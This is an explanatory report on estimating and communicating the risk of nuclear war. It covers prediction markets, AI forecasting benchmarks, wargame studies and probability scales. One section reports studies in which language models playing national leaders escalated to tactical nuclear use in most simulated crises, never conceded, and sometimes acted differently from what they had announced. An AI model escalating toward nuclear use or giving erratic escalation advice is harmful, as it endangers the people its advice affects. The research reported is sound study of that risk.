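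The most obvious problem with betting on nuclear war is that the winnings may be worthless. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a nuclear war happens, and the chance of one is 5%. If a buyer expects to survive, with the market still open and the dollar still worth having, in only one out of ten such wars, the contract is worth half a cent to them instead of five cents. The seller, meanwhile, may never have to pay. Both effects lower the price, and for a contract on extinction they lower it to zero.

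Long deadlines discourage trading in prediction markets because traders could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar paid in 2045 is worth about 47 cents today. Someone who thinks a catastrophe by then has a 5% chance should pay at most 2.4 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should pay at most 47 cents for the opposite contract. Together they offer less than 50 cents, which can't cover the dollar payout. So two people who disagree by a factor of five can't make a bet unless the platform pays interest on their stakes.

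Those who do trade in these markets may do it for the thrill, and with few other traders to correct them, a handful of bets can set the price. Karger and colleagues prefer to ask forecasters directly for probabilities, partly because such polls tend to be more accurate than markets on questions that take months or years to settle. Polls are also better at identifying skilled forecasters.

Finally, a market on war lets a soldier or official who knows about an attack in advance make money from that knowledge, and it gives anyone with influence over the decision a financial reason to use that influence. In early March 2026, The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported that several new accounts, spotted by the analytics company Bubblemaps, had made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before the strikes began.

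That week, the prediction market Polymarket offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by the end of March, by the end of June or before 2027. It advertised a 22% chance for the year. Polymarket took the contract down after critics objected to betting on mass death and to the opportunity for insiders to profit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the contract was up for only a few hours that Tuesday and drew close to $1 million in bets, while The Block reports at least $650,000. Polymarket also removed the public record of the trading, though it usually leaves old contracts on its site.

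The market's 22% price was a poor estimate of the chance of nuclear war. The contract's title mentioned a detonation, not an attack, so traders may have expected a test to count. Reluctance to tie up money until the deadline can't explain the high price, because the deadline was only ten months away. The opposite contract cost about 78 cents, so anyone confident there would be no detonation could have expected to earn 28% in that time. Such traders might have brought the price down with more time, but they had only a few hours.

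Other platforms have avoided the subject or written special rules for it. Tarek Mansour, chief executive of Polymarket's rival Kalshi, said that regulated prediction markets "are not allowed to do war markets". Kalshi did offer a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When he died, it settled the bets at the last traded price under a clause meant to stop people from profiting from a death. Such a rule may be decent, but with it the price no longer reflects the probability of the event named in the contract's title.

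In April, Polymarket removed another war contract, this time on American pilots shot down in the war with Iran. The company said it should never have posted the contract (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*). The US regulator had announced in March that it was preparing new rules for prediction markets.

Markets are better suited to some of the early indicators. A market on whether Russia and the United States will sign an arms treaty by the end of next year has a close deadline, and the winners can spend their money whatever happens. Negotiators could still trade on inside knowledge, but that would do much less harm than trading on inside knowledge of an attack.

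## Using AI systems to forecast and to simulate crises

Many of the methods above need more forecasts than people can easily supply. A full event tree can have hundreds of branches, and someone has to update all of them when the news changes. AI systems built on language models can now do this work cheaply, and on ordinary questions the best of them are about as accurate as superforecasters. Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models act in a nuclear crisis. The share of these simulations that end in nuclear use is not a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for one.

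### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model can answer a forecasting question on its own, but it has no information about events after its training ended. Developers therefore build a program around it, called a scaffold, to guide its research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the combined system as much like any other AI, but slower and more expensive because it does more work.

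The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, outlines the company Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest at the time. The system splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It collects recent information and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

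A developer can add a final step that corrects a system's forecasts for past errors. If events the system rated at 70% have happened 78% of the time, this step can change future forecasts of 70% to 78%.

Metaculus surveyed 39 developers who entered its autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots and concluded that differences in scaffolding matter much more when everyone uses leading models. Alexander (November 2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

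### Compared with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI points out that the systems can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems make their forecasts.

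In October 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and the top systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind was small enough to be due to chance. Cassi's system had also outperformed the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to nuclear forecasting than the questions generated from databases.

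However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the newer ones, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It reports that it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

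Metaculus compares bots with its professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores of a team of the ten best bots since 2024. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
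| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is practically a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, scoring −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest, the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

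### What the scores show about rare events

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with short deadlines. According to Metaculus, the 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament concerned events that would be settled between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers also lean towards the shortest deadlines. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that habits learned from short-term questions, such as expecting slow change, may mislead forecasters over longer periods. The warning was about people, but a developer who tunes a system on these questions could build in the same habit.

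Errors in very small probabilities also barely affect the scores. If a system assigns 1% to an event with a 0.1% chance, its Brier score for that question worsens by only 0.00008 on average. The gap between the best model and superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large. A system could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench while misestimating the probability of every rare event by a factor of ten.

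Corrections learned from ordinary questions could make small probabilities less accurate, as extremizing can. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises 70% to 78%, but it lowers 1% to 0.1%. Hundreds of past questions might support the first change and still provide almost no evidence for the second.

AI systems may also repeat what others have published. A system that searches for the risk of nuclear war will find the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1%. If it runs twenty times, it may find the same estimates each time, and its twenty similar answers are then no better than one. Good Judgment similarly points out that systems that rely on market prices have to change their forecasts when the market moves, even if traders are overreacting. In early March 2026, such a system could have picked up Polymarket's 22% for a nuclear detonation.

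Forecasters have recently been tested on at least one unprecedented event. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A single surprise is weak evidence that their forecasts were poor, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

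### Prompts and conditional questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model how to reason improves its forecasts. It tried 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about events in December 2024. The models are now old, and they were weak forecasters. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

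One prompt, "base rate first", had the model start with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the present case. It improved the score by 0.011, which could easily have been chance. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning clearly worsened the score, by 0.030. The resulting forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for a plain question, so they were more confident but not more accurate. A second study added combined prompts and two models trained to reason at length, and again no prompt reliably helped.

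For nuclear use, "base rate first" also leaves the model to decide which events count as similar, which is the hardest choice. They could be two bombings, 81 years without nuclear use or sixty near misses, and the model's output may not show that it had to choose.

Conditional questions are a more serious weakness, because every branch of an event tree poses a conditional question. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The specialists Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. De Neufville says AI forecasters now understand that probabilities have to add up to 100%. That helps make an event tree coherent, but its conditional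 probabilities can still be inaccurate.

The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers see only one outcome in the real world, but in the game they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they need, then compare the results with what the AI predicted. They could also test estimates of very small probabilities by replaying a position 10,000 times and counting how often a rare event follows. This would not show whether an AI that forecasts the game well can also forecast what real governments will do.

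### Working through a nuclear question

In nuclear forecasting, AI systems are most useful for tasks that people find too long or tedious. Alexander notes that asking people to forecast every combination of ten uncertainties would be crazy, but having an AI do it only costs a bit more. A system can look for routes to war that an analyst has left out, check hundreds of answers for contradictions, and redo the whole forecast each morning. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. This could make it much cheaper to track many early indicators.

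This example uses invented numbers to show how an analyst might check such a system. The analyst asks the system five times whether a state will detonate a nuclear weapon against an adversary in 2027, and gets probabilities of 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.1%, 1.1% and 4%.

She first reads the reasoning behind the highest answer and finds that it included nuclear tests, which the question excludes. She clarifies the wording and repeats the run, which gives 0.9%. She then finds that the two answers of 1.1% both come from Rethink Priorities' published estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war. She repeats those runs with published forecasts blocked and gets 0.6% and 0.8%. The median of the five is now 0.8%.

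The analyst then opens a new session and asks for an event tree, without mentioning the 0.8%.

| Adversaries | Chance of fighting in 2027 | Chance of nuclear use if they fight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| China and the United States | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| India and Pakistan | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| North Korea and the United States or South Korea | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
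| Total | | | 0.55% |

The total is lower than the direct forecast, so she asks what the tree has left out. The system suggests Russian nuclear use in Ukraine and a launch after a false alarm, and estimates their probabilities at 0.3% and 0.05%, which raises the total to 0.9%. This session had never seen the direct forecast. If it had, the model could have adjusted its numbers to match. Even so, the same model produced both estimates from much the same reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts would be.

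The analyst should now question the numbers that matter most. Scoblic gave a 25% chance that a conventional war between Russia and NATO would turn nuclear. Using that instead of 10% raises the first product to 0.5% and the total to 1.2%. The system can recalculate instantly, but someone still has to decide which figure is better supported.

The system's response to news also needs checking. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists several worrying events from 2026. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February with no successor. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and in July China tested a missile in the Pacific. If the system raises its forecast by a fifth for each of these three events, the forecast rises by 73% overall,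 since 1.2³ is about 1.73.

That would almost certainly be a mistake, because all three events happened before the system made its first forecast, which should already have taken them into account. The events are also connected, since Perry World House names American concern about China's nuclear build-up as one of the obstacles to extending New START. The analyst can test for this error by giving the system a year-old article and checking whether the forecast rises.

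The forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches. If the first half of 2027 passes quietly and the danger seems unchanged, the 0.9% forecast should drop to about 0.45% by July. A system that still forecasts 0.9% has doubled its estimate of the monthly risk, and the analyst should ask why.

### Language models as national leaders

In a simulated crisis, a language model plays a national leader and chooses what its country does, rather than forecasting what governments will do.

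In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. Stanford HAI's summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in some way, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. A model led each of two rival nuclear powers in scenarios such as a territorial standoff, a struggle over resources or a threat to the regime's survival. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the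 program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

The models played 21 games. Each took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

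GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. King's College London, where Payne works, reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That is higher than any figure in the table because it includes every game in which either side crossed the threshold. The scale also ranks threats of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a model that went straight to such a threat would apparently count as crossing the threshold without using a nuclear weapon.

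No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one.

In one game, Gemini extrapolated from GPT-5.2's past restraint just as the situation changed. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted that it would stick to conventional forces on what proved to be the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

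*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with single questions instead of long games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI built it from 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options.

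Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers. The choice of country affected the answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

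### Why the share of games is not a probability

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It crossed the nuclear threshold in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the CSIS questions. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%.

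The rest must come from other differences between the two studies, such as the story, the available options, the opponent's moves and the accidents. Results also varied between versions of the nuclear study. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before a summit in May 2026, reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time in an earlier version with seven models. In the later paper, with eight models, no model reached 2%. A result that can change this much can't be a measurement of the risk of nuclear war.

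These games also begin in a crisis, so at best they could estimate the chance of nuclear use once a crisis has started, not an annual rate. And the historical record suggests that real leaders behave differently. If they used nuclear weapons in 64% of serious crises, there would be less than a 2% chance (0.36⁴) that the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Chinese-Soviet fighting of 1969 and the Indian-Pakistani fighting of 1999 and 2025 would all end without nuclear use. Some of those crises were milder than Payne's scenarios, but real leaders, unlike a model playing a game, also have families, cities and armies to lose.

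Wargames with human players have some of the same limits. The organisers choose the crisis and may steer it towards nuclear use, as they may have done in the annual exercise that General Hyten described. But human players bring professional experience and some of the caution that goes with it. According to Jensen and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis without nuclear options. Stanford HAI cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use, though those games may have differed in other ways. The CSIS benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would threaten nuclear use more or less often than the models.

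Games with AI players are useful mainly because researchers can repeat them while changing one thing at a time. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows where the escalation in such games comes from and that researchers should find out. Payne's results suggest that deadlines could be one cause, although he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios they came with. A cleaner test would be to play the same scenario many times with and without a deadline. If the deadline made a large difference, it would be worth studying past crises to see whether deadlines affected leaders in the same way, since games with AI players cannot show how people behave.

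The results bear more directly on the risk from AI advisers. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use these models to advise human strategists. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An official with that control could still receive erratic advice, and one who asked a model only once would not see its answers vary. Five runs of the same CSIS escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

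## Reporting the estimate to people who must decide

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they left out the number and gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He authorised the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show what can happen when advisers replace a numerical estimate with a phrase.

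### Words and numbers

People attach very different probabilities to the same words. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 members of the public what probabilities they associated with 23 common words and phrases. *If You Say Something Is “Likely”* (2018), The Youth Times' reprint of their article, reports that most people's figures for "a real possibility" lay between about 20% and 80%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz with over 5,000 participants in which "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of any phrase. British officials define that phrase as 40% to 50%.

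Even the people who write a report may not agree on what it means. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about 65%, and was surprised that a senior reader at the State Department had taken it to mean much less. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

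Vague words also protect the people who use them from being proved wrong. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* notes that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, spoke of a "distinct possibility" shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That phrase would have been just as defensible if Russia had not invaded.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much such words reduce accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had chosen a phrase instead of a number, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

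| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we judge that" | 22% | 142% |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 7% | 55% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10% |
| Seven, as on the current US intelligence scale | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding reduced the superforecasters' accuracy most at the ends of the scale. With seven equal bands, it made their forecasts below 14% about a third less accurate on the median question, but those near 50% only 1% less accurate. Rounding changes a forecast of 1% to 7%, which makes the Brier score about 50 times as high if the event doesn't happen. That score is still excellent, so the percentage drops in accuracy make the loss look larger than it is.

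Rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score slightly across all forecasters. Many of them were probably overconfident, and moving a 0% or 1% forecast up to 7% saved them from their worst mistakes. So fine distinctions between small probabilities are useful only if the forecaster can make them accurately.

Nobody knows whether anyone can forecast nuclear war precisely enough for rounding to make the forecast less accurate. The forecasts in the study were made on average 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers had looked for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The study is therefore good evidence against rounding a skilled forecaster's answer about next month's election, but it doesn't show whether 1% is a better forecast than 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Even if the forecast is poor, a number is still better than a phrase, because readers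 may take a phrase to mean something the forecaster didn't intend.

The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Rounding the number addresses this better than using fewer probability bands. The Carnegie Endowment advises quoting probabilities of nuclear use to one significant figure, or perhaps only to the nearest power of ten, and stating the uncertainty prominently. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that even seven bands require overly fine distinctions, that analysts rarely use them, and that four would be enough. This argument has some force for busy analysts writing about everyday politics, but four bands would make matters worse for rare catastrophes, since the proposed scale appears to put everything below 30% in one band.

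### Official scales and the meaning of confidence

Some organisations try to standardise what words for probability mean instead. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out one scale in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses another, which GreenFacts reproduces.

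| US intelligence | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

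The IPCC also allows "extremely unlikely" for 0% to 5%. Its ranges overlap, so "unlikely" is formally correct for both a 30% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

Neither scale suits nuclear forecasts well. On the American one, the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 both count as "almost no chance", so readers can't tell the two forecasts apart. Few people would describe a one-in-20 chance of ten million deaths as almost no chance. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%.

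Both organisations also separate likelihood, the chance of the event, from confidence, the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election in a country they know nothing about, but with low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

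Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that years of revised guidance had not cleared up the confusion. In its example, an analyst says with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. An analyst with such poor evidence should not be almost certain. *Confident, likely, or both* mentions similar complaints about the IPCC's scales.

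A low-confidence forecast of 1% still makes sense. Even someone who knows little about two countries should think that a war between them tomorrow is very unlikely. Low confidence means that the number could change a lot when better evidence arrives. Knowing this is useful to a leader who can wait for the evidence, but a leader who has to choose today must act on the 1% whether confidence in it is high or low.

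### What to put in the report

A decision-maker needs six things from a forecast:

- the exact event and the deadline
- a central figure
- a range, and what the range means
- who produced the figures, how and when
- the main assumptions
- what would change the number, and by how much

People easily forget what a range represents. It might be the spread of answers from different people, one person's uncertainty about their own answer, or the results of several models. The Carnegie Endowment suggests showing leaders the individual estimates behind any consensus and asking advisers which route to nuclear use they think is most likely, because people can agree on a number for incompatible reasons.

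Here is a bad version of a nuclear forecast:

> Experts assess with moderate confidence that nuclear war is a real possibility in the coming decades. The risk is 3.17%.

And here is a better one, based on the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues:

> The chance that incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 1 January 2045 is about 3%. This is the average of two medians from spring 2024, 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. Half of the experts answered between 1% and 18.5%, and half of the superforecasters between 0.15% and 2.3%. These ranges show how much people disagreed and are not margins of error. The average gives the two groups equal weight and assumes that the risk has changed little since the survey. A conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would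 roughly triple the figure.

The second version is longer, but readers who disagree with it can adjust the estimate. For example, someone who trusts the superforecasters three times as much as the experts can work out that it should be 2%.

Forecasters need to state the conditions on an estimate as carefully as its deadline. Public accounts give two different conditions for the American estimate, from autumn 2022, of a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use. Matthew Bunn describes the condition as a threat to Crimea, while the Carnegie Endowment, quoting the journalist Bob Woodward, describes it as the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson.

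### The same risk in different forms

A forecaster can honestly describe the same risk in several ways that leave quite different impressions. For example, a policy that would lower the risk from the experts' 5% over about 20 years to 3.75% could be described as cutting it by a quarter or by 1.25 percentage points.

| Form | Figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% by 2045 | Readers may round it down to "no" |
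| Frequency | 1 in 20 by 2045 | A bigger number after "1 in" means a smaller risk |
| Annual | 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400 | Seems negligible, because it hides how risk builds up |
| Over a century | 23% | Assumes that the annual rate is known and stays constant |
| Relative effect of the policy | Cuts the risk by 25% | Sounds equally impressive for a trivial risk |
| Absolute effect of the policy | Cuts the risk by 1.25 percentage points | Sounds small even when millions of lives are at stake |

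The most useful figure is usually the total risk over the period the decision will affect. A government choosing a weapons system that will last 30 years needs the 30-year risk, while a family deciding whether to leave London needs the risk for the next month.

It is safer to report very small probabilities as both a percentage and a frequency, because the choice of format can greatly change the estimates people give. Expected deaths can also help readers tell tiny probabilities apart. For an event that would kill ten million people, a probability of 0.1% means 10,000 expected deaths, and 0.001% means 100.

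Forecasters should report a policy's relative and absolute effects together, because people can use the relative effect to rank policies but need the absolute effect to judge whether a policy is worth paying for.

### Deciding without agreeing

A measure that cuts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter removes 1.25 percentage points if the risk is 5%, and 0.25 points if it is 1%. Instead of settling who is right, a government can ask how low the risk would have to be before the measure stopped being worth its cost. If C is the cost, r the share of the risk removed and H the harm from the catastrophe in money, that break-even probability is

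p = C ÷ (r × H).

Suppose the government would pay up to $1 million to prevent one death. Ten million deaths then count as $10 trillion, and a measure that costs $5 billion breaks even at

$5 billion ÷ (0.25 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%.

| Cost | Break-even risk | At the experts' 5% | At the superforecasters' 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.2% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $50 billion | 2% | Worth it | Not worth it |
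| $200 billion | 8% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The government has to decide whose forecast to believe only for the $50 billion measure. The $5 billion measure would pass even if it cut the risk by just 15%, because its break-even risk would rise only to 0.33%. It would then fail, though, on the forecasts of the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.15% or less.

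The calculation works only if people agree on whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. Some of the experts in the 2024 survey thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch would increase the danger, so a higher estimate of the risk would give them a stronger reason to reject the policy.

### From 5 to 15 per cent

Numbers like these already influence policy. In early 2025, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, told the *Financial Times* that Washington had been very concerned that Vladimir Putin was considering using nuclear weapons. "Even if the probability went from 5 to 15 per cent", he said, nothing was more serious (Petrenko, 2025, *China dissuaded Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine*). The Carnegie Endowment says such concerns were part of the reason the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

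Blinken's remark is incomplete as a forecast because he gave no deadline and did not define nuclear use. The words "even if" suggest that he may have been using the figures as an illustration, not quoting an intelligence estimate.

The decision about weapons depended on how much sending them would add to the risk of a nuclear attack. An increase of ten percentage points would have been a good reason to hold them back, because it would mean one extra nuclear attack for every ten such decisions, on average, and most military advantages aren't worth that. But if the risk had risen to 15% because Russia was losing ground, and would have stayed there whatever Washington sent, holding the weapons back would not have reduced it. A forecast for a decision-maker should therefore give a separate probability for each option.

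Acting openly on such numbers also gives adversaries a reason to manipulate them. If Moscow learns that a 15% risk is enough to stop a delivery of missiles, it may try to make the risk look that high.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on any forecast of extinction by AI. A democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a number that the forecaster cannot explain does not provide one.

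Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to decision-makers. The first is to point to similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to use a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, which combines thousands of observed small impacts with the physics of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody should believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year just because the forecaster has a good record on elections.

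They add that a track record can hardly show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, with logarithmic scoring, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better.

That number is so large mainly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck swamps the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%, the better forecaster would gain 0.0025 per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the number needed would be

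(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

An organiser could collect that many rare events, but hardly any would resemble extinction by AI, so the objection about aliens still stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour AI policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts at least let people see who has been right about AI progress.

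The argument about justification is the hardest to answer, and it is strongest for measures that place heavy burdens on people who reject the forecast. Banning a technology because of a disputed 1% risk needs more justification than the median forecast. A rough estimate is enough to justify a crisis hotline, which restricts nobody's freedom. The argument is also weaker for nuclear war than for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and nuclear forecasters can reason from existing weapons, past crises and one war in which nuclear weapons were used.

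### Guarding against ruin

The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb would rather prepare for catastrophes than try to forecast them. When a few extreme events cause most of the damage, accurate forecasts of everything else have little value. A society also can't average its losses over time if one of them destroys it. A 1% annual risk of ruin looks tolerable, but it leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasters' work on such risks a "masquerade", because good scores on ordinary questions don't measure skill at forecasting extreme events.

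Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting was meant to improve answers to questions that would soon be settled, some of which may provide early warning of something worse, and was never meant to measure extreme risks. They concede that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

They describe the dispute as one about alarms. Any alarm can miss a real threat or go off when there is none, and better forecasters make fewer of both mistakes. In their illustration, an alarm that catches 84% of real threats also goes off in 50% of harmless cases if superforecasters run it, and in 67% if ordinary forecasters do. Catching 99% of threats raises those false alarm rates to 90% for superforecasters and 96% for ordinary forecasters. They would leave the choice of how sensitive to make the alarm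 to policymakers, because it is a question of values.

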